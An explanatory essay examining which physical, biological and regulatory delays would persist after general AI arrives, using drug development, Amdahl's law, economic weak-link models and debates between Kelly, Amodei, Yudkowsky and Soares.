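# How long real-world change would take after general AI: slow experiments, drug trials and other physical delays

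## The question and the terms it needs

General artificial intelligence (general AI) is an AI system that can do the intellectual work of human experts in nearly every field. It would read, calculate and plan far faster than people. But the speed of thinking does not determine how fast much of the world changes. Cells divide at their own rate, a laboratory mouse lives two or three years, a slow disease takes years to worsen, and builders need years to finish a large factory. If general AI existed tomorrow, what would still take years, and why?

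Medicine is the main case because new drugs pass through a fixed order of steps that companies and regulators document in detail, which makes the delays easier to find than in most fields. Medicine also includes what may be the slowest test, a trial of a drug against aging, because the drug's full effect on a human life shows only after decades. The answer matters for public planning, since a government that expects much longer healthy lives within ten years should plan its pensions and hospitals differently from one that expects them within fifty.

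### When the clock starts

Any estimate of a delay needs a starting point. A usable one comes from Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Amodei heads the AI company Anthropic and worked earlier in biology and neuroscience. He dislikes the term "AGI" and writes "powerful AI" instead, by which he means a system with several properties at once:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, among them biology, programming, mathematics and engineering.
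- It can use whatever a person working remotely can use, from text and video to a mouse, a keyboard and the internet, and it can order materials and direct experiments that way.
- It carries out tasks of hours, days or weeks on its own and asks for clarification when it needs to.
- It has no body, though it can operate existing robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- Its owners can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, on separate tasks or together.

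Amodei sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He repeated the definition word for word in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), where he wrote that such a system could be one to two years away, or considerably further.

Amodei's definition sets a higher bar than general AI requires, since a system could match ordinary experts without matching laureates. The word "superintelligence" is best kept for systems far beyond human experts. The definition also assumes that millions of copies are running on the first day. If the first general AI were so expensive that its owners could run only a few thousand copies, the delay would be counted from an earlier date and would look longer, even though nothing about cells or patients had changed. The speed is the least speculative part of the definition, because Amodei based it on the systems of 2024, which could already read a page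 in a couple of seconds and write one in about twenty.

The question is pressing in late 2026 because AI systems already do a good part of the work of AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026) reported that the company had an "automated research intern", a system that can do several days of a skilled researcher's work when the research is clearly specified and a person directs it. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks over many steps) for every workday of human labor. People still set the priorities and judged the results, and more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reported that between March and October the agents' estimated success rate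 without help rose from 13% to 35% on tasks of that length, and from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours. OpenAI warned that part of the rise may come from a change in which tasks its researchers hand over.

Anthropic uses a slightly different measure, the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude "led". Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic put this share at 26% in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task if it completes most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic found no area of the work in which Claude operated fully on its own.

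Producing more work does not necessarily make research proportionally faster. Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports, from a company filing, that Anthropic's engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. This multiple is called the acceleration factor, and METR gave it a plausible range of 1.3 to 3. The two figures have different baselines, and volume of code is a poor measure of work. Outsiders also cannot fully check METR's estimate, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Still, a large gap between activity and progress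 would be expected if, as OpenAI's September post says, the tasks hardest to automate take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the bottlenecks. A bottleneck is the step or input that limits the whole once the others become fast or plentiful. AI research is a favorable case because its experiments run on computers, whereas biologists have to wait for tissue.

### Two extreme answers

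Amodei rejects two extreme positions. The first is that the world would change within seconds or days, because a superior intelligence would improve itself and then solve every scientific and practical problem almost at once. He replies that building hardware and running biological experiments take time that no intelligence can remove. This is convincing, since a single necessary cell culture that takes two weeks would rule out an answer of two days, but it doesn't establish whether the delay is one year or forty.

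The opposite extreme is the view that real-world data and social obstacles already limit progress so much that better-than-human intelligence would add very little. Amodei says the economist Tyler Cowen and the journalist Matt Yglesias have raised this as a serious concern, though he doubts that either fully holds the view. He responds that he can think of hundreds of scientific and even social problems where a large group of very smart people would drastically speed up progress, especially if they could also direct work in the physical world. This is a judgment from experience, not a measurement, so skeptical readers will want to see examples.

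Most writers fall between these positions, including Amodei, who expects the mixture to vary by task and field. So the dispute is mostly about how many experiments a cure needs, how long each one lasts, and how many of them better reasoning could make unnecessary.

### Four sources of delay

The delays in a slow project can be divided into waiting time, serial rounds, limited capacity, and permission and diffusion. Amodei has his own list of factors that limit intelligence, but this division is more convenient for estimating how many years a project will take.

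Waiting time is the part of an experiment's length that the physical or biological process sets. Bread dough, for example, needs a few hours to rise. A better baker can choose a faster yeast and warm the kitchen a little, but too much heat kills the yeast, and no amount of thought can make dough rise in one minute. Waits in biological research are much longer. Amodei gives days or even weeks for growing cells or letting chemical reactions finish, months or more for animal experiments, often years for experiments on people, and decades for studies of long-term outcomes.

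The number of serial rounds multiplies the waiting time. A round is one cycle of designing an experiment, running it and learning from it, and rounds are serial when each must end before anyone can design the next. Suppose a gardener wants a tomato that is both sweet and resistant to disease. She can grow forty varieties in parallel in one summer, which takes no longer than growing one. But she can't tell which two to cross until the fruit ripens, so she crosses them in the second summer and sees the result in the third. More land would not shorten this wait, but a better guess about which plants to cross might, if it let her skip the first planting. Skipping rounds through better guesses is the main way intelligence could shorten a chain of experiments.

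Limited capacity creates queues. A scan of an injured knee takes half an hour, yet the appointment may be six weeks away because the hospital has one scanner. Only the half hour counts as waiting time, because a second scanner would shorten the six weeks. Research has queues for laboratory space, trained technicians, manufacturing plants, and patients who have the right disease and are willing to join a trial. The supply of patients is the hardest to increase. AI companies also have a queue for human attention. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports an Anthropic finding that the company's agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the constraint at Anthropic once Claude was writing so much of the code.

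Permission and diffusion depend on other people. A family with finished drawings, a builder and the money may still wait months for a building permit. In medicine, permission comes from ethics committees and drug regulators; elsewhere it can require a new law. Amodei has complained that Congress can take several years to act, and that in that time AI could go from an amusing toy to the country of geniuses. Diffusion is the spread of a working technology through firms, institutions and daily life. If someone invents a much better window this year, most houses will lack it for a long time, because owners replace windows when the old ones fail. Amodei is more hopeful about the diffusion of medicines than about legislation, because he thinks medicines generally reach patients once somebody has developed them.

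It helps to separate these delays because they have different remedies. Money can buy a second scanner, but it does not make dough rise any sooner. A legislature could shorten a regulator's review, with some loss of safety, but it cannot make a tumor grow faster so that a trial ends sooner. A single project can also involve more than one kind of delay. A four-year trial might consist of two years spent finding patients, which is a matter of capacity, and two years spent watching them, which is waiting time, so the total does not show how much of the delay general AI could remove.

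### The path of a drug

Most new drugs begin with a biological target, usually a protein whose activity contributes to a disease. The cholesterol drug evolocumab, for example, targets PCSK9, a protein that reduces the liver's ability to clear LDL cholesterol, the harmful kind, from the blood. Geneticists had found that people born with a defective copy of the PCSK9 gene have low cholesterol and fewer heart attacks, which suggested that blocking the protein would protect other people too. Few targets have such strong evidence. For many diseases, researchers have only experiments in cells and mice to go on, and they may not learn that they chose the wrong target until the drug fails in patients years later.

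Once researchers have a target, they look for a molecule that acts on it. They screen large collections of compounds, or raise antibodies, as with evolocumab, and then improve the most promising ones in rounds. In each round they make a set of variants, test how strongly each one acts on the target, whether it also disturbs other proteins and how long it survives in the body, and use the results to design the next set. The candidate is the molecule that does well enough in these tests to justify the expense of development.

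Toxicologists then test the candidate in animals, commonly one rodent and one non-rodent species, to find out which doses are harmful and which organs they damage. Meanwhile, other teams work out how to manufacture it in pure, consistent batches. Before testing the drug in people, the company needs permission from a regulator, which in the United States is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and approval from an ethics committee.

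Human testing has three main phases:

| Stage | Who takes part | What it is mainly for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phase 1 | A few dozen people, often healthy volunteers | Safety, and how the body absorbs and removes the drug |
| Phase 2 | Dozens to a few hundred patients | First signs of benefit, and the right dose |
| Phase 3 | Hundreds to tens of thousands of patients | Proof of benefit against a placebo or an existing treatment |

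The phases follow this order partly because of regulation and partly because each one provides information the next one needs. Phase 1 shows which doses are safe enough to try on patients. Phase 2 gives a first estimate of the benefit, which statisticians need to calculate how many patients Phase 3 must enroll. A company can overlap the phases, or build a factory before it has the results, if it accepts the risk of wasting the money. After Phase 3, the regulator reviews the data and decides whether to approve the drug. Then insurers or health services settle what they will pay, doctors learn when to prescribe the drug, and the company keeps monitoring for harms too rare for the trials to have detected. The whole process usually takes more than a decade, and most candidate drugs fail.

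Researchers running a trial must wait for its endpoint, the outcome used to judge the treatment, such as death, a fracture or the growth of a tumor. For a drug like evolocumab, which lowers LDL cholesterol, the endpoints that matter to patients are heart attacks, strokes and deaths. Only a small share of patients suffer one in any given year, so a trial must either enroll very many people or run for a very long time. LDL cholesterol falls within weeks of the first injection, so it can serve as a surrogate endpoint, a quicker measurement that regulators accept in place of the outcome patients care about. The FDA approved evolocumab in 2015 because it lowered cholesterol. In 2017, a trial in more than 27,000 patients confirmed that it also prevented heart attacks and strokes.

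Surrogate measurements are medicine's closest substitute for waiting, but they can mislead. In the 1980s doctors gave certain drugs to heart attack survivors because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which were associated with sudden death. When researchers later ran a large trial that counted deaths, more patients died on two of those drugs than on the placebo. Nobody could have learned this from the heartbeat recordings, which had improved. Before researchers can trust a quick measurement, they need trials long enough to compare it with the slow outcome, and for a new kind of treatment those trials may not exist.

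## Why steps done one after another set a minimum time

The data doctors already had on the heart-rhythm drugs did not contain the answer, so someone had to run a trial and wait. Several writers have generalized this to AI, arguing that if a goal requires several rounds of testing, one after another, the waiting times add up to a minimum that faster thinking cannot shorten.

### Thinking and work

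The technology writer Kevin Kelly made the argument in *Thinkism* (2008), an essay on his website, The Technium. He was answering believers in the "Singularity", the almost instant transformation that Amodei also rejects. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had predicted it by 2045. Kelly imagined that an AI expected to cause it appeared on Kurzweil's 97th birthday, February 12, 2045, and concluded that "not much" would happen the next day.

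Kelly contrasts this with a scenario he found among the believers. In it, the AI takes over the internet's idle computing power within hours, spends a few more hours working out how artificial proteins fold, and emails orders to a dozen laboratories. Two days later, a courier delivers proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny device for building more advanced devices. Kelly objects that this confuses intelligence with work. He uses "thinkism" for the belief that thinking about a problem smartly enough will solve it. The scenario also includes no failures, such as a protein that folds wrongly and forces the AI to order a second batch.

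Kelly's best example is particle physics. He writes that without a collider, physicists would learn nothing new about subatomic particles even if they were a thousand times smarter. Amodei makes nearly the same point, that particle physicists already have a wide range of theories but too little data to choose between them. If two theories fit every observation on record, any reasoner, however brilliant, can work out which is simpler and design an experiment to distinguish them, but somebody still has to run it.

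He is less convincing on biology, where he claims that no intelligence could work out how the human body functions by reading all the published literature. That may be true, but he doesn't show that the literature lacks the necessary clues. How much unused knowledge it holds is an empirical question. His weaker claim, that most experiments on living things take days, months or years, is enough for the argument.

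Kelly also writes that scientists will someday simulate a cell on a computer and run the simulation much faster than life. But they will have to check it against real cells, which will go only as fast as the real cells do. This is a good reason not to expect a trustworthy simulation in the first week. The argument is weaker over longer periods, because researchers could check a simulation once and then use it in thousands of projects.

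Kelly restates his argument in The Technium's *The Thinkism Fallacy*, where he lists data, experience and creativity as things besides intelligence that solve problems. A general AI would presumably be creative, so data and experience matter more here, since both come from contact with the world. Kelly hopes AI will speed up science significantly, and he thinks it would ask questions no human would. But he claims that achieving something as difficult as immortality would still take many generations of experiments on living organisms.

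### Five limits on intelligence

Amodei frames the question in terms of what economists call the marginal return to an input, the extra output from one more unit of it while everything else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei wants people to ask how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. He names five things that could hold back a very intelligent system.

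- The outside world moves at a limited speed. Besides cells and animals, Amodei includes hardware, communication with people and even existing software. He adds that an AI's own learning is subject to this limit whenever it has to learn from the physical world.
- Data may be missing. In particle physics, he suspects that even a superintelligence might do little better than today's physicists, except by helping to build a larger accelerator sooner.
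- Some systems are inherently unpredictable. His example is the three-body problem, the motion of three objects that pull on one another by gravity. Small errors in such a system grow exponentially. If an error doubles every day, a measurement a thousand times more precise extends the forecast by only about ten days.
- People impose constraints. An AI that respected human interests would not break laws or harm people to save time, and it could not simply change habits or governments. Amodei says that regulation or misplaced fear has reduced the impact of nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators, all of which work technically.
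- Physical laws are absolute. Nothing travels faster than light, and every bit that a computer erases costs a minimum amount of energy.

Missing data delays a project when someone has to collect it. Unpredictability causes delay indirectly, because researchers who can't calculate an answer in advance have to run the experiment and watch. Human constraints can add years to a project or prevent it altogether.

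Amodei infers an "unavoidable constant delay" from the speed of the world and the need to do some steps in sequence. Each experiment or hardware design takes a certain time, and researchers must repeat the process a certain number of times to learn what they cannot deduce by logic. He is therefore very skeptical that even powerful AI could fit a century of biological progress into one year, because too many things would have to work on the first attempt, including animal experiments and the design of microscopes and expensive laboratories. Because the delay is constant, once thinking takes up almost none of the schedule, an AI ten times smarter or faster finishes at nearly the same time, unless it also finds a way to need fewer or shorter experiments. Amodei expects AI to build better AI, but by the same reasoning he thinks the effect on other sciences will eventually be limited by factors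 other than intelligence.

Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around many of these limits over time, for example by replacing some animal experiments with tests on cells. A commenter in an online discussion, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, goes further and asks how anyone could be confident that most of these bottlenecks are unavoidable, given far more intellectual labor than civilization has ever spent on any topic. The objection is fair for any single step. A mouse study takes six months with current methods, and nobody has proved that no better method exists. But if even one six-month step remains in the chain, the project takes at least six months, however much the other steps are shortened.

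### A formula for the whole project

Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, express the argument as a simple formula:

Total research time = (compressible time ÷ acceleration factor) + non-compressible time

Compressible time is everything that AI or robots can do faster, from reading papers to handling samples. Non-compressible time is the waiting time.

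They apply it to an imaginary three-year project, about the length of a doctorate. Of its 36 months, 24 go to thinking work such as reading, planning, analysis and writing, and 12 go to laboratory work, including 3 months of waiting. They assume AI speeds up the thinking by a factor of 2 or 100, and the compressible laboratory work by a factor of 2 or 25. The high factors come from the upper range of gains other researchers had reported for particular tasks. The entries below are the project's total length in months.

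| | Laboratory work at today's speed | Laboratory work 2 times faster | Laboratory work 25 times faster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thinking at today's speed | 36.0 | 31.5 | 27.4 |
| Thinking 2 times faster | 24.0 | 19.5 | 15.4 |
| Thinking 100 times faster | 12.2 | 7.7 | 3.6 |

In the best case, thinking takes 0.24 months (24 ÷ 100), laboratory work takes 0.36 months (9 ÷ 25) and waiting still takes 3 months, for a total of 3.6 months. The project runs ten times faster, and waiting rises from 8% of the total time to 83%.

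If AI speeds up only the thinking, even a hundredfold, the project still takes a year, because people carry out the laboratory work as slowly as before. An AI that plans experiments very well but relies on people to carry them out is in roughly this position. Once both the thinking and the laboratory work are fast, speeding them up further makes little difference. If AI did all the compressible work a thousand times faster, the project would take 3.03 months instead of 3.6. No speed-up of that work could bring the total below 3 months, so the project, which originally took 36 months, can never run more than 12 times faster.

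Computer engineers know this limit as Amdahl's law. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors help only with the part of a program that they can share, while the rest takes as long as ever. If *p* is the share of the original time that one can speed up, and *s* is the factor by which one speeds it up, then:

Overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*)

As *s* grows without limit, the last term approaches zero and the overall speed-up approaches 1 ÷ (1 − *p*). In the doctoral project, *p* is 33/36, so the limit is 12. Engineers use the law to decide what to improve next. In the 3.6-month version of the project, doubling the speed of thinking and handling again would save about 0.3 months, while halving the waiting time would save 1.5 months. AI with very fast thinking would therefore gain most by shortening or avoiding experiments.

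The limit of 12 depends on the three months of waiting time, which Hebenstreit and colleagues chose as an illustration and did not measure. If 9 of the 12 laboratory months were waiting time, as they might be in a study of aging mice, the same AI would cut the project only to about 9.4 months, and the limit would be a factor of 4. With one month of waiting time, the project would take about 1.7 months and the limit would be 36. Hebenstreit and colleagues expect fields to differ in this way. Work on computers or on cells in a dish could come close to their highest factors, while work on whole animals would gain much less.

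They also treat the project as a single line of tasks, although real teams do several things at once and projects sometimes stand idle. They believe these two omissions roughly cancel out. The formula also fits queues poorly, because extra equipment shortens them but faster thinking does not.

### Several rounds in a row

The doctoral project has a single block of waiting time, whereas a drug or a new technique usually takes several rounds. If all the rounds are alike, the total becomes:

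Total time = number of rounds × (thinking time ÷ its acceleration factor + handling time ÷ its acceleration factor + waiting time)

A treatment might take eight successive mouse studies to get right. If each study lasts six months, and researchers need three more months after each to analyze the result and plan the next one, the program takes 72 months, or six years. If analysis and planning were a hundred times faster, it would take 48.2 months. Even with instant thinking it would take 48 months, because the eight six-month studies would still have to run one after another.

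So a program of this kind gets much shorter only if it has fewer rounds or shorter ones. If a better theory let the researchers skip four of the eight studies, they would finish in two years. They could also start each study before the previous one ended. If the mice showed a clear trend after three months and the team began the next study then, the eight studies would take 27 months instead of 48. But if the trend reversed in the last three months of a study, the team would have to go back a round.

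Companies postpone some steps only to avoid wasting money on a drug that fails, so counting the steps in past projects will overstate how many had to be done one after another.

### What parallel work can buy

More laboratories can sometimes replace rounds, at a price. Suppose that a treatment involves three choices, such as a drug, a dose and a schedule, with ten options for each. Working in sequence, researchers would test ten drugs and keep the best, then test ten doses of it, then ten schedules, for a total of 30 tests in three rounds. Alternatively, they could test every combination at once, which takes 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 tests. If each test lasts six months, the choice looks like this:

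| Plan | Rounds | Tests | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One choice at a time | 3 | 30 | 18 months |
| Drug and dose together, then schedule | 2 | 110 | 12 months |
| Every combination at once | 1 | 1,000 | 6 months |

The parallel plan saves a year and requires 33 times as many tests. It would also reveal a drug that works badly on most schedules and very well on one, which the step-by-step plan could easily miss. But the number of tests grows by a factor of ten with each additional choice, so testing every combination can replace two or three rounds, but hardly eight. For eight choices, the step-by-step plan needs 80 tests and the parallel plan needs 100 million, which would take two billion mice at twenty per test.

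Parallel testing also works only if the researchers can list every option beforehand. They can do this for doses, but often not for the most important question, how to respond to a surprise. If a drug cures the mice but damages their livers, the next round might test a version that the liver breaks down differently, which nobody would have listed before seeing the damage. A better theory would help, because researchers who can foresee the likely surprises can prepare for them in the first round.

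Scientists could also use parallel capacity to run many unrelated projects. Amodei thinks that many major biological discoveries, perhaps most, do not depend on one another and could be pursued side by side. He therefore allows for "massive parallelism" on top of the constant delay. The computer scientist John Gustafson made a similar point about Amdahl's law in 1988, when he observed that people who get a larger computer usually take on larger problems instead of just running the old ones faster. A research project's minimum time likewise does not limit how many projects can finish when that time is up. If general AI started a thousand four-year programs on its first day, the public might see very few results for four years and then a great many at once. Running that many programs would also require enough laboratories and animals, and that capacity would take time to build.

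### The scarcest input in an economy

Economists reach a related limit by asking how well one input can replace another. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2018) starts from the "cost disease" that the economist William Baumol described in 1967. When productivity rises quickly in an industry, as it did in farming, its products become cheap and its share of the economy shrinks, while slowly improving industries take up a larger share. Growth then depends more and more on what is essential but hard to improve.

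The model behind this idea treats output as the joint result of many tasks. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give a simple version:

Y = (Y₁ʳ + Y₂ʳ + … + Yₙʳ)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Y is total output, and Y₁ to Yₙ are the amounts that each task contributes. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, the tasks replace one another poorly and the exponent r is negative. A huge number raised to a negative power is almost zero, so a task with huge output adds almost nothing to the sum. If every task except one becomes infinitely productive, total output equals the output of that one task. Economists call a task that limits output in this way a weak link.

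Amdahl's law is the special case where σ is 0.5. Then r is −1, and the formula becomes 1/Y = 1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + … + 1/Yₙ. Here Y₁ is the number of projects per year that a laboratory could complete if it only had to do the first step, so 1/Y₁ is the time that this step takes per project, and the formula adds up the times of all the steps. A lower σ makes the bottleneck tighter. If nine of ten equally productive tasks become infinitely productive while the tenth stays the same, output rises tenfold when σ is 0.5, but only about 2.7-fold when σ is 0.3.

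Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 as their main value. Studies of how easily firms replace workers with machines mostly find values between 0.3 and 0.7, and Jones and Tonetti argue that the value for individual tasks must be lower. They also point to the share of American business income that goes to computers, which rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the internet boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to about 3.0%, although computing power has grown enormously. If computing could easily replace everything else, its share should have risen. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) writes that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive, because a person still has to decide which calculation is worth doing.

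This is reasonable evidence that weak links have mattered in the economy so far, but weaker evidence about research with general AI, because the estimates come from workers and machines in ordinary industries. Nobody has measured how well thinking can replace laboratory experiments. General AI could also take over the decisions about what to calculate, which are the bottleneck in Jones's example.

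The economic model also differs from a chain of experiments in that workers can move between tasks. When machines take over nine tasks out of ten, the workers who did them can all help with the tenth. In the example with σ at 0.3, if each task had employed a tenth of the workers, moving everyone to the last task would raise output about 27-fold instead of 2.7-fold. Adding staff does not shorten the waiting time in an experiment, because more biologists can't make a mouse age faster.

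Aghion and colleagues apply the same formula to the production of ideas to ask what would happen if AI became superintelligent. They divide tasks into cognitive and physical ones. If intelligence can keep improving the physical tasks, output can grow explosively along with intelligence. If physical tasks can be improved only up to a fixed limit, they hold output back however intelligent the AI becomes. They note that computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, while power plants have become only modestly more efficient and are limited by thermodynamics. Optimists and skeptics disagree largely about which of these two cases describes biology. The formula can't settle the disagreement, because its result depends on which case is assumed.

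### The numbers that theory cannot supply

The economic model's forecasts depend heavily on its assumptions. In Jones and Tonetti's preliminary paper, yearly growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of automation, but explodes around 2060 if the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry did. Bayesian Investor argues in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) that even their fastest scenario, with growth of 13% by 2040, is too slow, and expects at least 30% because they think automation will come sooner. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes the disagreement mainly to economists' belief that weak links are a serious constraint. Someone who accepts the formula could still side with either the economists or the optimists, depending on how quickly they expect the weak links to disappear.

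The formula for rounds allows an equally wide range of answers. A cure could arrive two months after general AI if it takes two rounds of one month each, or thirty years after if it takes ten rounds of three years each. Both are consistent with everything Kelly and Amodei argue. In his essay on The Technium, Kelly refers to "many generations" of experiments without giving a number, while Amodei guesses that a successful drug would need "a few tries" in clinical trials. The number of rounds could also change over time. Aghion and colleagues discuss the possibility that researchers find the easy ideas first. An AI would be better at finding ideas, but it wouldn't change which ones are left to find, and each new discovery might take more rounds than the last.

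Waiting times are much easier to find than the number of rounds needed. Biologists know how fast the cells they study divide and how long their mice live, and drug companies record when each trial began and ended. But if a team ran eight studies, the record shows only how many it needed with what it knew at the time, and a team that understood the disease better might have needed three.

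## How far better reasoning can replace experiments

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think the need for experiments would slow a very intelligent AI much less than people expect. They are the authors of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, and they answer the serial argument in its online supplement, on a page titled *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*

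They accept the arithmetic of Amdahl's law but reply that thinking can also reduce the number of experiments and shorten the rest, and they list six ways to do this.

### Six substitutes for waiting

A reasoner may find the answer in existing observations. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one group of medical papers linked Raynaud's syndrome, in which fingers turn cold and numb, to thick blood and clumping platelets. A separate group of papers showed that fish oil made blood thinner and reduced clumping. Hardly anyone had connected the two. Swanson proposed fish oil as a treatment, and in 1989 a small trial found that it helped patients whose Raynaud's was not caused by another disease. So the literature holds some unused knowledge, contrary to Kelly's pessimism. But Swanson still needed the trial to find out whether he was right, and reading doesn't help if nobody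 has made the relevant measurements.

Sometimes a quicker test can answer the same question as a slow one. Doctors traditionally confirmed tuberculosis by growing the bacteria from a patient's sputum, which takes weeks because they divide slowly. A machine that detects the bacteria's DNA gives a result in about two hours, without waiting for the bacteria to grow. But it also detects DNA from dead bacteria, so doctors still need cultures to tell reliably whether a treatment is working.

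Many quick, unreliable tests can together give a reliable result. Suppose a test on liver cells correctly predicts whether a drug is safe 70% of the time. If the errors are independent, the majority result of 25 such tests is right 98% of the time. But the errors are often not independent. In 2006, six volunteers in London received an antibody called TGN1412, which had looked safe in monkeys and in human cells in a dish. Within hours, all six had a violent immune reaction. The immune cells that probably caused it carry the drug's target in people but not in those monkeys, so testing more of the monkeys would not have revealed the danger.

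Researchers can also run several tests at once and separate the effects afterward. A laboratory testing twenty compounds could add a different random half of them to each of many dishes, then calculate what each compound does. This works well if the effects add up. But twenty compounds form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and if the compounds in many of these combinations interact, the laboratory needs so many dishes that it gains nothing.

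The boldest suggestion is to build faster laboratory equipment out of living things. An AI might order one bacterium with the genes for every drug it plans to test, instead of waiting for a laboratory to make each drug. It might also develop a bacterium that responds to radio signals and so carries out instructions much faster than a technician. Genetic engineers have used bacteria to make human insulin since 1978, so the idea isn't absurd. But such a bacterium would itself take rounds of development, and it would mostly speed up the handling. It may still take months to find out whether a drug slows a disease, even if the drug takes only an hour to make.

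The remaining option is to skip the test and prepare for every likely result. When doctors suspect bacterial meningitis, for example, they give antibiotics that cover the usual causes before the laboratory has identified the bacterium. With a stroke, they have to scan the brain first, because a clot-dissolving drug can save a patient with a blocked artery but kill one with a burst artery.

How much people rely on these substitutes depends on how expensive the experiment is. *If Anyone Builds It* contrasts software engineers, who write code that doesn't quite work and then fix it, with the builders of space probes, who spend a long time getting the probe right and equip it for experiments they may not think of until after launch. Medical researchers may likewise have run some mouse studies because that was cheaper than working out the answer. Those studies would be the easiest for AI to eliminate.

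### Relativity and the human genome

Yudkowsky and Soares support their argument with the example of general relativity, Albert Einstein's theory of gravity. They write that scientists took eight years to test it on new data, which British astronomers collected by measuring how starlight bent around the sun during the eclipse of May 29, 1919. In their view, the wait didn't delay any real progress, because careful thinkers could already tell that the theory was correct. It explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not.

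The eight years are misleading, because Einstein completed the theory in November 1915, three and a half years before the eclipse. His 1911 prediction came from an incomplete theory and gave only half the bending he later calculated. Astronomers tried to test it in 1912 and 1914, but rain and then the outbreak of war stopped them. Einstein therefore corrected his error by reasoning, before anyone had managed to measure the bending. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's argument better than their own version of the story does.

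Mercury's orbit also partly supports the view that better reasoning can replace experiments. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported in 1859 that the orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's theory allowed. Astronomers now put the excess at 43 arcseconds per century, about a hundredth of a degree. Einstein explained it 56 years after Le Verrier's report. But Le Verrier had found it in observations going back to 1697, so Einstein didn't have to wait for data that generations of astronomers had already collected.

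The match with Mercury was also convincing because Einstein's theory had no adjustable number he could tune to produce it. A theory of a disease usually has dozens, such as how tightly each protein binds and how quickly each type of cell dies, and several theories can therefore fit the same data. So biologists would rarely be justified in trusting a theory as early as Einstein's admirers trusted his.

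Yudkowsky and Soares add that a civilization with spaceflight could have tested relativity in less than a day by checking the clocks on satellites. That is true, but in 1915 the first satellite was 42 years away. A quick test often depends on equipment that takes a long time to build. They also say that the makers of GPS satellites hedged by including two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't. In fact, engineers used a simpler hedge on a test satellite launched in 1977, a correction for relativity that they could switch on from the ground. They watched the clock for about 20 days without the correction, saw that it ran fast by almost exactly the predicted amount, and switched the correction on. They were able to prepare for both outcomes because the switch cost little to add.

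Their other case is the Human Genome Project, the international effort to sequence human DNA. Its planners expected it to take fifteen years and cost $3 billion, and it ended in 2003, two years early and $300 million under budget. Yudkowsky and Soares present this as what happens when intelligent people keep working on their bottlenecks, and say that most of the mapping was done in the last two years. The fastest progress came earlier, in the year or so before the draft of June 2000, when laboratories had installed many new automated machines and were racing a private company, Celera. The 2003 version also lacked about 8% of the genome, mostly repetitive stretches that the machines of the time could not piece together. Researchers filled most of these gaps only in 2022, using machines that read much longer pieces of DNA.

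The Human Genome Project is good evidence that money and better machines can speed up work that can be done in parallel, but it provides little evidence about experiments that must be done one after another. Laboratories can read different stretches of DNA at the same time, and each reading takes hours. Drug developers can rarely run their experiments in parallel or finish them that quickly. Geneticists first linked the PCSK9 gene to cholesterol in 2003, the year the project ended, but the first drugs against its protein, including evolocumab, reached the market only in 2015.

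### What the same data can tell a better reasoner

Yudkowsky made a more extreme claim years earlier in a short story, "That Alien Message". Stars begin to flicker in code, transmitting a picture at one bit per second. Humanity in the story is full of Einsteins and has ten years to study each picture before the next arrives. After a few pictures, it has worked out much of the physics of the senders' world. The humans stand for a fast AI, and the slow, rather dim aliens stand for us. Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence with a webcam would have thought of general relativity, at least as a hypothesis, by the time it had seen three frames of a falling apple.

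Information theory limits how much a reasoner can learn from each observation. On average, a yes-or-no observation can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. A perfect reasoner therefore needs about 30 such observations to single out one hypothesis among a billion equally likely ones, because 2³⁰ is roughly a billion. A weaker reasoner who rules out only a quarter each time needs about 72. Yudkowsky believes that human scientists, including Einstein, are far from the limit. Since one modern experiment can record billions of bits, the limit alone does not rule out finding the answer after a single round of experiments, but whether this is possible depends on how many of those bits are relevant to the question.

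A video of a falling apple would reveal very little about the law of gravity, according to the computational physicist who blogs as titotal. Two apples do attract each other, but a gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. A video of two apples falling side by side even looks like evidence against Newton, because they don't appear to move toward each other. To measure the attraction between two objects in the 18th century, Henry Cavendish had to build an apparatus with a 160-kilogram ball and an enclosure to keep out drafts. More video would hardly help, because later frames repeat what earlier ones have already shown. titotal accepts that an AI could have discovered the laws of physics far faster than people did from the same experiments, but thinks it would still have needed those experiments.

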